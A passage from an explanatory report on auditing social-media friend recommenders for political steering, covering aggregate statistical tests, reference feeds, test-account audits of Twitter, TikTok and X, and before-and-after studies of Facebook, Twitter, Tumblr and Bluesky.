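Testing users one at a time can miss a small push that affects all of them. The shift that each user can receive unnoticed grows with the number of users tested. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent across 10,000 users, the auditor must set the false alarm rate for each user's test at 0.0005 percent, which raises the limit for each user from 0.10 to 0.24. Cen and colleagues make a similar adjustment by capping each user's false alarm rate at one divided by the number of users.

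If the platform raises the average opinion in everyone's list by 0.02, there is an 86 percent chance that every user passes. But averaging the gap over all users makes the shift easy to detect. One user's gap has a standard error of 0.2 × √(2/30) ≈ 0.052, and the average of 10,000 independent gaps has a standard error a hundred times smaller, about 0.00052. The test statistic is therefore 0.02 / 0.00052, or about 39.

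This average needs to keep the sign of each gap, so that upward and downward shifts can cancel. V drops the sign, so it would be the same whether the platform pushed everyone towards one side or pushed half the users each way. But a signed average, like the matched-pair test, misses a platform that pushes the two sides apart, and a plain average gives little weight to a few very influential users. Huleihel and Refael acknowledge that their test could miss a platform that promotes a candidate only to the few users most likely to tip an election.

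An auditor could calculate the average gap with all users weighted equally, with users weighted by eigenvector centrality, and separately for each side. The table gives the expected test statistics for 10,000 users, half on each side, when the 20 most central users each have 1.5 percent of total centrality.

| Pattern in the suggestions | Chance that any user fails | All users equally | Weighted by centrality | Each side separately |
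|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Everyone's list 0.02 higher | 14% | 38.7 | 5.7 | 27.4 and 27.4 |
| One side's lists 0.02 higher, the other's 0.02 lower | 14% | 0 | 0 | 27.4 and −27.4 |
| Lists of the 20 most central users 0.10 higher | 13% | 0.4 | 8.6 | 0.3 and 0.3 |

The last two rows assume the central users are evenly divided between the sides. Counting each side separately gives four tests, so a cut-off of about 2.5 in either direction keeps the overall false alarm rate near 5 percent. Each kind of steering in the table exceeds this cut-off in at least one column, while the individual tests would probably miss all three.

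If half of a network's links came from the recommender, as in the earlier example, raising everyone's suggestions by 0.02 would raise the weighted average opinion by only about 0.005. But a platform facing only individual tests could shift suggestions much further and still pass, because, as Cen and colleagues note, it can check in advance whether it will pass on a given set of inputs. If it raised every list by 0.10, about 43 of the 10,000 users' lists would fail, and it could adjust those before the audit. The weighted average would then rise by about 0.025, enough to move a network's average from 0.49 to above the middle of the scale.

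As in the matched-pair test, the large test statistics in the table shrink if the recommender suggests the same popular accounts to many people. If any two users' gaps have a correlation of 0.01, the statistic of 38.7 falls to about 3.9. At a correlation of 0.1, the statistic falls to 1.2, which is no longer significant. The auditor has to estimate this correlation from the data, for example by checking how often the same people account for the gaps.

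If the gaps are independent, however, even an average gap of just over 0.001 is statistically significant with 10,000 users. The auditor should therefore decide beforehand how large a gap is acceptable and test whether the actual gap exceeds that limit, as Huleihel and Refael do with ε₁.

The aggregate test also requires a change to Cen and colleagues' procedure. They shuffle the two feeds for each user so that the auditor doesn't know which is the baseline. That works for testing whether two feeds are distinguishable, but it makes the sign of each gap random, so any common direction cancels out in the average. The auditor could stay blind by randomly labeling the two systems A and B once and using the same labels for every user.

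Audits should test for changes in individual users' opinions and use aggregate tests as a supplement, because large individual changes can cancel out in the aggregate. In the model studied in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023), a recommender can drastically change individual users' opinions while the population's opinion distribution stays the same. This would happen, for example, if equal numbers of users moved from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.7 to 0.3.

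### Who chooses the reference

The result of the comparison depends largely on which aims count as legitimate when the reference feed is built. Huleihel and Refael leave that choice to domain experts, and in their example they count advertising revenue as legitimate. If links that harden users' opinions also make them view more advertisements, the reference feed would affect opinions in the same way as the real one, and the platform would pass.

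The company's relevance-only version of the recommender could also steer users' opinions, like the relevance scores in the matched-pair test. The auditor could ask for a version trained only on links that users made without a suggestion, though earlier suggestions will have influenced some of those links too.

Huleihel and Refael point out that there is more than one fair way to filter content, so they suggest comparing the platform with a set of references. Suppose three recommenders that use only relevance suggest people whose opinions average 0.49, 0.50 and 0.53, and the real system's suggestions average 0.52. The real system looks biased by 0.02 compared with the middle recommender, but its average is within the range of the three. Using several references protects an honest platform from being judged against one arbitrarily chosen reference, but it also lets a dishonest platform steer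 opinions further without being detected.

If the real system falls outside the range, the cause may still be innocent, such as a filter that removes more rule-breaking accounts from one side. The auditor can add the real system's other components to the relevance-only version one at a time, starting with this filter. If adding the filter closes the gap, the filter explains it, and the auditor can examine whether the filter is justified. A gap that remains after the auditor adds every documented component would be much stronger evidence of targeting, though not of an effect on opinions.

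### Keeping users' data private

Cen and Shah recommend testing with hypothetical users. The auditor would still see content that real people wrote, but could work with each item's numerical features and discard them after the test. Huleihel and Refael argue that anonymized data are safe enough for an outside audit, because nobody would publish them and the auditor would have no reason to identify anyone.

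Friend suggestions are harder to anonymize because each item on the list is a person. If the list is based on mutual friends, an auditor who knows a few of the people on it might also work out who received it. Hypothetical users are less useful too, because a recommender that relies on mutual friends uses each user's place in the network. The auditor therefore has to invent friendships between the hypothetical user and real people, and the result may depend on which people the auditor picks.

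The aggregate test offers a partial solution, because the auditor needs only the average gaps and their standard errors. The platform could score the suggestions on its own computers and release those numbers. But the auditor should supply the scoring rule. Cen and Shah warn that someone could design the features that describe content so that a regulation has no effect. If a platform's opinion scores ignored the issue on which it was steering users, the audit would miss the steering.

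### Whether the audited system is the one in use

All of these tests assume that the platform answers the auditor with the same system it uses for everyone else. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) observe that companies usually know about an audit or can easily detect it, which lets them adjust their answers. Their protocol requires the company to answer a large set of queries without knowing which ones the auditor will use. The company therefore can't alter only the answers that matter to the audit, which makes manipulation easier to detect afterwards.

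An auditor can also check whether the platform's answers are plausible. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) distinguishes the model a platform shows its users from the one it shows the auditor. The auditor uses knowledge of the task to define a set of models the platform might reasonably be using. For friend recommendations, the set might include recommenders that give a lot of weight to mutual friends. If the answers don't fit any of these models, the platform may have manipulated its answers. A careful platform could still give false answers that look plausible.

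Cryptography can tie an audit to one model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the company publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that it can't change the model's weights or training data unnoticed. The auditor then sends the company a calculation to run, and the company returns the result with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets anyone verify that the company ran the calculation correctly on the committed model, without seeing the weights or the data. The calculation could be the average gap between real and relevance-only suggestions.

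Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that auditing a simple recommender could cost as little as $10. They tested a small model on film ratings, so the cost for a network with hundreds of millions of users is unknown. Their method reveals the model's general design, though not its weights, and it doesn't protect against manipulated training data.

A company could still commit to one model and use another for its real users. To check for this, the auditor could collect suggestions that volunteers received and ask the company to reproduce them with the committed model. The company would have to commit to the inputs and any random choices when it showed each suggestion, or it could make them up later to fit. If 1 percent of real suggestions came from a different system and could not be reproduced, a random check of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1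 percent did, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance. The volunteers would also have to include the kinds of users the company might target. If it targeted only 20 highly influential people, for example, a random sample of the whole network would probably miss them.

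## Audits with test accounts

Auditors can observe a live recommender without the company's help by creating test accounts, operating them according to fixed rules and recording whom the platform suggests. The company can't show auditors a different system from the one its users see unless it recognizes the test accounts.

### How the design works

In the simplest version, the auditor creates two accounts that differ in one respect, such as whether the first person they follow is a Democrat or a Republican. Both log in on the same schedule and follow, say, the first five people the platform suggests. The auditor records every suggestion and stops when the networks reach a set size. Each account also has a control account that starts by following the same person but chooses friends without using the suggestions. The auditor estimates how the suggestions affect whom a user follows by comparing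 each account's final network with that of its control.

Even identical accounts receive somewhat different suggestions, so the auditor has to measure this noise. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) did so by running pairs of accounts with the same characteristics and behaviour. For example, if two identical accounts shared 70 percent of their suggestions and two accounts with different politics shared 60 percent, only the 10-point difference could be due to politics.

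The auditor also needs to know whether the platform has detected an account's assigned politics. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes a check on 25 accounts that researchers trained to look left-leaning or right-leaning. Training counted as successful if more than 35 percent of an account's recommended videos were political and more of those matched its assigned side than the opposite side. But the auditor should not discard accounts that fail this check. If a platform pushed everyone to the right, the failed accounts would be the left-leaning ones, and dropping them would hide the push.

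### Twitter's "Who to Follow" in 2022

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, carried out the first audit of this kind on "Who to Follow", during the 2022 US midterm elections. For each of five close Senate races, they created four accounts, two that began by following the Democratic candidate and two that began by following the Republican. The 20 accounts had nondescript names, blank profiles and no stated interests, and they never posted, liked or shared anything.

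In each pair of accounts with the same starting candidate, one account used Twitter's suggestions. Twice a day, it logged in, followed everyone in the "Who to Follow" box except paid promotions, then refreshed the page and did the same again, adding four to six people per session. The other account did not use the suggestions. Twice a day, it followed six people whom its friends had recently retweeted, chosen at random with more weight on those retweeted more often. Duskin and colleagues call this second method social endorsement.

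For comparison, the researchers sampled 100 recent followers of each candidate. In total, 928 of these followers remained after others had deleted their accounts, been suspended or gone private. Each test account stopped adding friends when it had as many as the median real follower of its candidate, which took three to eight weeks.

To label the politics of the people the test accounts followed, the team first identified 6,721 influential left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. A person counted as left-leaning or right-leaning if at least 80 percent of their election-related retweets came from that side's influential accounts. Everyone else counted as neutral, including people who shared no political content. The table gives the average results.

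| Starting candidate | How the account found friends | Density | Reciprocity | Friends on the candidate's side | Tweets about misleading election claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | Twitter's suggestions | 0.18 | 0.77 | 41% | 0.076% |
| Democrat | Friends' retweets | 0.07 | 0.61 | 51% | 0.065% |
| Democrat | Real followers | not measured | not measured | 47% | 0.11% |
| Republican | Twitter's suggestions | 0.19 | 0.72 | 20% | 0.21% |
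| Republican | Friends' retweets | 0.13 | 0.61 | 79% | 0.74% |
| Republican | Real followers | not measured | not measured | 43% | 0.62% |

With Twitter's suggestions, users' networks looked more like echo chambers in structure. They had higher density (the share of all possible follows among a user's friends that exist) and higher reciprocity (the share of existing follows that run both ways), and they broke into fewer separate pieces. This may be partly because of the kind of people Twitter suggested. For the Democratic accounts, the median suggested friend followed about 9,200 others, compared with about 1,900 under social endorsement. People who follow thousands of others are likely to follow each other even if they have little in common.

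The result for partisan makeup was the opposite. Twitter's suggestions produced the least one-sided networks, retweets produced the most one-sided, and real followers fell in between. The difference was much larger for accounts that started with a Republican.

A less one-sided set of friends does not necessarily mean more contact with political opponents. Duskin and colleagues report an index of ties across party lines, which was 0.61 for the Republican accounts that used suggestions. That value comes from counting every friend who is not right-leaning as an outsider, including neutral ones. So many of these accounts' new friends may have had nothing to do with politics, although two of the accounts ended up following more left-leaning than right-leaning people.

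The third question was about exposure to misleading claims. The team matched everything that each account's friends posted in election week against a database of false or unsupported stories about the voting. Accounts that started with a Republican and used suggestions could have seen 102 such tweets on average, compared with 1,439 under social endorsement. For the Democratic accounts, the averages were 45 and 67, but such tweets made up a larger share of all tweets for the accounts that used suggestions. These figures count what friends posted, not what Twitter displayed, and they may include tweets that corrected a false story because the matching relied on keywords.

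In all five Republican pairs, the account that used suggestions had the lower share of misleading tweets. If the method of finding friends made no difference, all five pairs would still differ in the same direction about one time in 16. The size of the gap makes chance a less likely explanation, but five pairs is a very small sample. Twitter also suspended one of the 20 accounts and temporarily stopped others from adding friends.

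The audit found no sign that "Who to Follow" was creating political echo chambers, but it did not test for targeting, because its control was another way of finding friends rather than a recommender that uses only relevance. The suggestions drew Republican accounts away from their starting side much more than they did Democratic ones. This difference could be a sign of targeting, or it could have arisen because Twitter favoured popular accounts. The median suggested friend had between 8 and 18 times as many followers as the median friend found through retweets. A matched-pair test that took popularity into account could help to decide between these explanations. Duskin and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot explain why the system behaved as it did.

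A follow-up study, *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025), recorded the feeds of 18 of these accounts in November 2022. On a scale from −1 for left to 1 for right, the average author in Twitter's ranked feed was about 0.12 further right than in the chronological feed. This average differed by 1.54 between accounts with mostly left-leaning friends and accounts with mostly right-leaning friends. At that time, a recommender that changed whom people followed could therefore have affected what they read far more than the ranking of posts did.

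All of this describes Twitter in the fall of 2022. The company has since changed its algorithms and restricted access to its data, and Duskin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody could repeat the study. No later audit appears to have used test accounts in this way to study account suggestions on X, TikTok, Instagram, Threads or Bluesky. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's more recent work on X's suggestions relied on volunteers.

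### Driving a recommender towards a goal

An auditor can also use a test account to try to change what the platform recommends. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for doing this automatically on TikTok, which recommends videos one at a time. The auditor picks a goal, such as being shown sad videos about mental health. The software scores each video from 0 to 1 on how closely it matches the topic and how negative its sentiment is, then chooses an action such as liking, watching or skipping.

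The framework uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. The reward for an action depends on how close the next video is to the goal:

reward = 1 − distance / √2

Dividing by √2, the largest possible distance, keeps the reward between 0 and 1. If the goal is a score of 1 on both measures, a video that scores 0.1 on both earns 0.10, and one that scores 0.8 and 0.6 earns 0.68. The software keeps an estimate, Q, of the long-run value of each action for each type of video, and updates it after every step:

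new Q = Q + α (reward + γ × best Q for the next video − Q)

Here α sets how quickly the estimates change and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose liking a certain type of video has an estimated value of 0.50. The software likes one, receives a reward of 0.68, and is then shown a video where the best action has an estimated value of 0.60. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the estimate for liking the first type of video rises to 0.57, which makes the software more likely to like such videos.

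On the live platform, Le and colleagues used a fixed rule instead of this learning process, because learning requires thousands of videos, processing 1,000 would take at least eight hours, and TikTok sometimes stopped the accounts from watching more. Each account liked a video if a classifier was confident enough that it matched the goal, and otherwise skipped it. The researchers tried seven goals, with one run each, and compared the results with a control account that only scrolled.

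After about 100 videos, the account that liked pet videos had received three times as many of them as the control, and the one that liked sports videos had received twice as many sports videos. Liking sad videos regardless of topic made no clear difference. The account that liked sad videos about mental health had received twice as many of them as the control after 125 videos. That account then skipped every video, and the ratio had risen to three by the end of the run. The classifier mislabeled the topic of about a fifth of the videos the team checked by hand.

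These runs show that the recommender is responsive, meaning it gives users more of what they appear to want. A slant imposed by the platform would push all users in the same direction, whatever they appeared to want. In an invented example on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), a test account that follows left-wing users receives suggestions with an average opinion of 0.35, and one that follows right-wing users receives suggestions averaging 0.75. The gap of 0.40 measures responsiveness. If a recommender based only on relevance would have given them 0.30 and 0.70, the gap would be the same, and the slant is the extra 0.05 that both accounts receive. Outsiders can measure the gap, but they can't measure the slant without knowing what the relevance-only recommender would have suggested.

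An auditor could adapt AutoLike to friend suggestions by having it follow or ignore suggested people, with the goal of filling the list with accounts from one political side. Running it for each side in turn would show whether the recommender responds equally to both. If it took 20 follows to fill the list with right-wing accounts and 40 to fill it with left-wing ones, the auditor would need to look for the cause, which might only be that the platform had more active right-wing users to suggest.

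### Tests by news organizations and campaign groups

News organizations and campaign groups have run many tests with new accounts since 2024, but nearly all examine posts. One exception is a Wall Street Journal analysis published shortly before the 2024 US presidential election. Its reporters created X accounts in five states and selected only nonpolitical interests, such as crafts and sports. X often suggested Elon Musk as the first account to follow. The Journal does not report how often this happened. Musk also had more followers than anyone else on X, so a recommender that favours popular accounts would probably suggest him too.

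About half of the posts in these accounts' feeds were political, and pro-Trump posts appeared about twice as often as pro-Harris ones, although the most-seen account belonged to Harris's campaign. Four of the five states were battlegrounds, where political posts may be more common. Fortune (2024) reported that up to 83 percent of the posts in its own test accounts' feeds on X were political.

Feed tests are a poor substitute for tests of friend suggestions. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) describes two accounts that followed 64 politicians from eight parties. Only 20 percent of the posts in their "For You" feeds came from people they followed. X selected the rest from strangers, so a slant in such a feed is weak evidence of whom X suggests as friends.

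The feed tests often find more right-wing than left-wing content. People vs Big Tech's *X and TikTok algorithms favour the far right* (2026) used six accounts on each platform, which a coalition of campaign groups created before France's municipal elections. Half followed left-wing parties and politicians, and half followed right-wing ones. On X, 20 percent of the official political posts shown to the left-leaning accounts came from the far right, while 6 percent of those shown to the right-leaning accounts came from the radical left.

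The method may have caused part of this difference. The testers paused on all political posts and scrolled past everything else, so the left-leaning accounts also paused on far-right posts, which X may have counted as interest. The test lasted five days, and only 112 of the posts on TikTok came from parties or politicians. TikTok objected to the small sample and said new accounts do not reflect how people normally experience the platform.

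Räsänen, Lehtonen and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms and Democracy*, report a larger test with 24 accounts on Instagram, TikTok and X in Finland, France and Romania. Of the 1,151 posts that researchers could classify politically, 58 percent were right-wing, 26 percent left-wing and 16 percent centrist. Even accounts that had signalled an interest in the left received 182 right-wing posts and 59 left-wing ones. The results varied widely, though, and right-wing posts outnumbered left-wing ones in the left-leaning phases of only seven of the 12 accounts.

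A survey of 3,063 young adults in the same countries gave a different result. Twenty-nine percent thought their feeds leaned left and 25 percent thought they leaned right. Räsänen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because platforms have personalized real users' feeds over a long time. But people may also misjudge their feeds, and respondents strongly on the left were far more likely than those strongly on the right to say the content matched their views very poorly.

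*In Germany, social media algorithms are pumping out huge amounts of far-right* (Nieman Lab, 2025) describes a test conducted before Germany's February 2025 election. Nearly three quarters of the partisan content that TikTok and X recommended favoured the AfD, a far-right party polling at about 20 percent. Democracy Reporting International found a similar pattern on TikTok and Instagram before the same election, but says its data cannot identify the cause. Poll support is a poor baseline if the party's supporters post more than others or attract more engagement, and none of these testers could see what a feed ranked only by relevance would have shown.

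With only one test account, an auditor can mistake a platform's response to the account's behavior for a slant in its recommendations. For *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms*, Dupré (2026) searched for neutral words such as "synagogue" and found antisemitic posts in the account's main feed within 20 minutes. Dupré had also opened some of the hateful search results and browsed the accounts behind them, without liking or following any, so Instagram may have been responding to that browsing. A second account that made the same searches but opened only harmless results would have helped to show whether it was.

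### How many accounts, and how realistic

Duskin and colleagues' audit had only 20 independent observations, one for each account, even though the accounts followed 7,693 different people. Each suggestion depends on whom the account already follows, so one unusual early friend can affect hundreds of later suggestions.

Suppose the average opinion of an account's final network varies between similar accounts with a standard deviation of 0.2. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d between two groups at the 5 percent level, the auditor needs about

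n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 / d)²

accounts in each group. For a difference of 0.10, that is about 63 accounts per group. For a difference of 0.02, it is about 1,570. The largest of the tests described here, by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, used 120 accounts on X in four groups of 30. Test accounts can therefore reveal a strong push but would probably miss a small one spread across all users. Creating more of them is difficult, because platforms ask for a separate phone number or email address for each and block accounts that behave like bots, quite apart from any legal obstacles.

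Artificial behaviour can also distort the result. Mosnar and colleagues asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts and found that the recommender may have ignored some of their likes and follows. Following people through TikTok's website did not seem to work even for ordinary accounts. In an audit of friend suggestions, failed follows would leave the test account with no network, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the platform ignores users' choices. Auditors can check after each session that the platform has recorded every new connection.

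Platforms use an account's location to choose suggestions. Auditors often set the location with a proxy server, which makes an account appear to connect from somewhere else. If the left-wing accounts all seem to be in one city and the right-wing accounts in another, the auditor can't separate the effect of politics from that of location. Duskin and colleagues reduced this problem by starting with both candidates in each race, so that each state had as many Democratic as Republican starting points.

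Results can also go out of date quickly. Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier TikTok audits after more than three years, and the work took about nine months. One of the original studies had found that following someone influenced recommendations most, but the repeat found that watching a video did. Mosnar and colleagues could also reach completely different findings from the same data by choosing another measure. An auditor who suspects steering around an election would therefore need to have accounts running months earlier and to have chosen the measure in advance.

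The main limitation of test accounts is that they have no opinions, so they can show what a platform recommends but not whether its recommendations change people's minds. Measuring that requires experiments on real users. Test accounts also can't show whom real people would follow. Duskin and colleagues' accounts accepted every suggestion, and about 20 percent of the friends added by accounts that started with a Republican were right-leaning. If a real user given the same suggestions accepted 30 percent of the right-leaning ones and 10 percent of the others, about 43 percent of the new friends would be right-leaning, the same share as among the Republican candidates' real followers. These acceptance rates are invented and other explanations would fit equally well, but the example illustrates how users' choices could make their networks much more one-sided than the suggestions they receive.

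## Changes visible in real network data

Outsiders can sometimes study how real users respond to a friend recommender without running an experiment. If a platform introduces or replaces its recommender on a known date, and the data shows when each link was made, researchers can compare the links users made before and after. The comparison reflects which suggestions users accept, something test accounts cannot show. But it only works if nothing else that affects links changed at the same time.

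### The launch of "People You May Know"

Facebook launched "People You May Know" on March 26, 2008. *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data* (Malik and Pfeffer, 2016) estimates the feature's effect using a record of friendships in Facebook's New Orleans network, which other researchers had collected from visible profiles. Malik and Pfeffer counted the new links each day and the triangles those links completed. A triangle is a set of three people who are all friends with each other, so a link between two people with six mutual friends completes six triangles.

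Their method, regression discontinuity, fits one line to the days before the launch and another to the days after it. In its simplest form, the equation is

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂A + β₃xA + error

Here y is the measurement for a given day, x is the number of days since the launch (negative before it), and A is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. β₂ is the gap between the two lines at the launch date, which estimates the immediate effect, and β₃ is the change in slope.

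Before the recommender launched, users made an average of 314 new links a day. Malik and Pfeffer estimated a jump of 319 links a day when they gave more weight to days near the launch, and 201 when they gave more weight to distant days. The estimated increase was therefore between 64 and 102 percent, and their summary that the recommender "nearly doubled" new links reflects the higher estimates. Triangles per new link rose by 64 percent, from about 6.0 to 9.9, as one would expect from a recommender that suggests friends of friends.

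Malik and Pfeffer also describe a 2014 analysis of the same data by Zignani and colleagues, which found that about 60 percent of the extra links joined people who could have become friends on Facebook more than six months earlier. Some of these people might eventually have become friends without a suggestion, so the jump could overstate the long-term effect.

The data cover only about 52 percent of the network's users, and 41 percent of the records have no date. Malik and Pfeffer assumed that the undated friendships already existed when the data began. If some formed later, the daily link counts are too low, and some early links appear to complete triangles that did not exist yet. These gaps make the size of the effect uncertain, but they are unlikely to have created a jump on the launch date.

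Another problem is that consecutive days resemble each other. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.7 and fades steadily over longer gaps, 100 days contain about as much information about the average as 18 independent days. Malik and Pfeffer did not model this correlation, so their margins of error are probably too narrow. They did check other dates for similar jumps. For triangles per link, the method found them only on seven consecutive days around the launch, which makes a chance result much less likely.

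### Who gained followers on Twitter

Twitter introduced "Who to Follow" on July 30, 2010, and extended it to all users over about a week. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compared the four weeks before the rollout with the four weeks after it. New links rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. Accounts with at least 100,000 followers gained new followers about 50 percent faster than before, while those with fewer than 10,000 gained them about 15 percent faster.

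Su and colleagues explain this with a simple model of a friend-of-friend recommender. It picks someone the user follows at random, then picks someone that person follows. Every follower an account has is another route by which the recommender can reach it. In a random network, the chance of suggesting account j is therefore approximately

number of j's followers / total number of links

If users accept suggestions of all accounts at the same rate, the recommender increases every account's followers by the same percentage. But popular accounts were already growing more slowly. Those with more than a million followers grew by about 0.1 percent a day, while those with 100 to 1,000 grew by about 0.3 percent. If the recommender adds 0.05 percentage points to both, the larger accounts grow 50 percent faster and the smaller ones 17 percent faster. Users were also more than three times as likely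 as average to accept a suggestion of one of the most popular accounts, according to records from 2015.

This could shift influence towards one political side without any targeting. Suppose very popular accounts and all other accounts gain equal numbers of new followers, and supporters of a new tax attract 60 percent of the new followers in the popular group and 50 percent in the other. If growth then speeds up by 50 percent for the popular accounts and by 15 percent for the rest, the supporters' share of all new followers rises from 55 to 55.7 percent. An auditor would have to subtract this popularity effect before treating the rise as a sign of steering.

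Su and colleagues reconstructed the links from a snapshot taken a year later, so they missed any that users had deleted by then. They warn that their results apply only to the period around the launch. Without "Who to Follow", users might have turned to public lists of popular accounts, which could have concentrated attention even more.

### Accepted suggestions on Tumblr

Comparing a network before and after its recommender launched shows the recommender's combined effect on all users. With records of individual suggestions, researchers can also compare users who accepted a suggestion with users who found an account on their own. Aiello and Barbieri had such records for Tumblr from January 2015 onwards. They also studied the photo-sharing site Flickr but had no data on its recommendations, so their findings about accepted suggestions come only from Tumblr.

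The researchers grouped users who had joined within 30 days of each other and had followed the same first few blogs in the same order. Within each group, they compared users whose next follow came from a suggestion with users who found their next blog independently. They measured the variety of these next follows with normalized entropy, which is 0 if everyone follows the same blog and 1 if everyone follows a different one. If two of four users follow one blog and the other two follow another, the normalized entropy is 0.5.

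Across about 25,000 groups, the people who had accepted a suggestion followed a wider variety of blogs. This may be because Tumblr shuffled its suggestions, so similar users saw different ones. However, the matching could not account for every difference between the two sets of users, and people who accept suggestions may already be more adventurous. The result also doesn't measure variety of opinion, since four users could follow four different blogs that all support the same party.

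### Newer evidence from Bluesky and Facebook

These three studies describe recommenders from 2008 to 2015, and companies have changed their systems many times since. The closest recent work on links is about Bluesky, a network similar to X whose follow records are public. In June 2024, Bluesky introduced starter packs, lists of up to 150 accounts that a newcomer can follow with one click. *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues, 2025) analyzes all 335,416 packs that users created by the end of 2024.

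Bluesky does not record who used a starter pack, so the researchers looked for users who had followed many accounts at once and matched each batch to the most similar pack. They attribute about 20 percent of all links on the network to packs, and up to 43 percent of new links on the busiest days. The most influential pack, a list of "pro-democracy accounts", produced about 7 million links.

Four weeks after joining a pack, members had gained 85 percent more new followers than similar accounts outside packs. The researchers matched accounts on characteristics such as age, activity and existing followers, but not on fame outside Bluesky. A well-known journalist new to Bluesky might have been added to a pack because of their fame and gained the followers anyway. The researchers calculate that the result would hold even if a hidden factor made one account in a matched pair three times as likely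 to join a pack, but fame could plausibly make a larger difference.

Users create the packs themselves, so *Who Belongs Together?* (2026) describes them as a form of recommendation without an algorithm. A sudden growth in links to one political side may therefore come from enthusiastic users, even if the platform's own recommender has not changed.

The most thorough recent before-and-after study examines Facebook's feed instead of its friend suggestions. Meta announced in February 2021 that it would show users less news and political content, and reversed the policy in January 2025. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, compared reactions to posts by 40 US news organizations with reactions to posts by 21 other pages, such as those of shops and sports leagues. Their measure of the effect, a form of difference-in-differences,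 is

(news reactions after / before) / (non-news reactions after / before)

Between 2021 and 2024, average reactions fell by 78 percent for news and rose by 78 percent for the other pages. News reactions were therefore about 88 percent lower than if they had followed the same trend as the other pages (0.22 / 1.78 ≈ 0.12). A general loss of interest in Facebook is unlikely to explain the drop, because reactions to the other pages rose and reactions to news nearly doubled when Meta ended the policy.

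Matching dates alone would have been much weaker evidence. The researchers let an algorithm find 11 points where the pattern of news reactions changed, then looked for events that could explain each one. Their list of 399 company announcements averaged about one every eight days, so almost any date would have been close to an announcement. They link a change in April 2020 to the presidential election seven months later, although the pandemic had just begun. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) also found changes that coincided with new algorithms, but could not rule out outside causes.

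In Talaga and colleagues' data, the correlation between one week's reactions and the next was also very high, at about 0.985. With a correlation that high, nine years of weekly totals contain about as much information about the average as four independent weeks. The researchers allowed for this when they tested whether reactions simply followed the number of posts. They say they cannot tell whether the change in visibility affected public opinion.

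### When users found themselves following a new president

Follow lists can also change for reasons unrelated to recommendations. After Donald Trump's inauguration on January 20, 2025, some Facebook and Instagram users complained that their accounts had automatically started following him, Vice President JD Vance and Melania Trump. Meta denied forcing anyone to follow them, according to the BBC's *Meta denies forcing users to follow Trump accounts*. The White House manages the official accounts for the president, vice president and first lady, and had updated them for the new administration. Archived versions of two of the pages carried the names of Joe and Jill Biden.

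People who had followed the president's official account under Biden continued to follow it under Trump. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy director, explained in CBS News' *Meta says it didn't force users to follow President Trump* that when Barack Obama left office in 2017, Facebook gave the new administration an empty page and copied the followers across, assuming that people were following the institution. Swann's (2025) PolitiFact fact-check, *No, Meta isn't forcing users to follow Trump*, rated the claim of forced follows false.

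The handover explains most of what users described, but some said they had never followed these accounts or could not unfollow them. Meta replied that people might have forgotten an earlier follow and that unfollow requests could take time while the accounts changed hands. An auditor could check for earlier follows using dated records from both the old and new pages. The new page's records alone would not be enough, because copying followers across could give every entry the date of the handover.

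During the 2017 handover, Twitter mistakenly made about 560,000 people follow Trump's official account, including some who had previously unfollowed it, Fortune (2017) reported. This error is not evidence of intent. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, apologized for it.

In DeGroot's model, an ordinary handover of an official page changes x, the opinion at the other end of a link, but not W, the pattern of who listens to whom. A before-and-after count of the new page's followers would still show an enormous jump on inauguration day, although nobody had accepted a suggestion. Meta had also announced earlier that month that it would recommend more political content, so a researcher using that count could easily attribute the effect of one change to the other.

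### Comparing how far posts travel

When outsiders have no dated change to study, they often compare how many people see posts from different accounts. Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing The Secret Power*, did this for X with millions of posts about the war in Ukraine and the 2024 US election. For each post, they calculated

number of views / number of the author's followers

In the Ukraine data, the median was 0.246 for posts without links to other websites and 0.033 for posts that linked to news outlets. The gap was similar but smaller in the election data. Political stance made almost no difference for ordinary users, with medians of 0.049 for Trump's supporters and 0.048 for his opponents.

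Individual accounts differed much more. Trump's median was 0.13 and Kamala Harris's was 0.03. The Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news outlet, had a median of 0.084, while the Russian state outlet RT had a median of 0.007. Galeazzi and colleagues consider algorithmic intervention the most likely explanation, but say they cannot establish it without access to the algorithm.

The researchers tried to rule out differences between audiences by comparing how often viewers reposted what they saw. RT and the Kyiv Independent had similar rates. Trump's rate was lower than Harris's, which the researchers take as a sign that his reach did not come from a more active audience. But a post that spreads far beyond its author's followers, for whatever reason, reaches many people with only a passing interest, which would also lower the rate. Some of RT's followers may also have lived in countries that blocked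 it.

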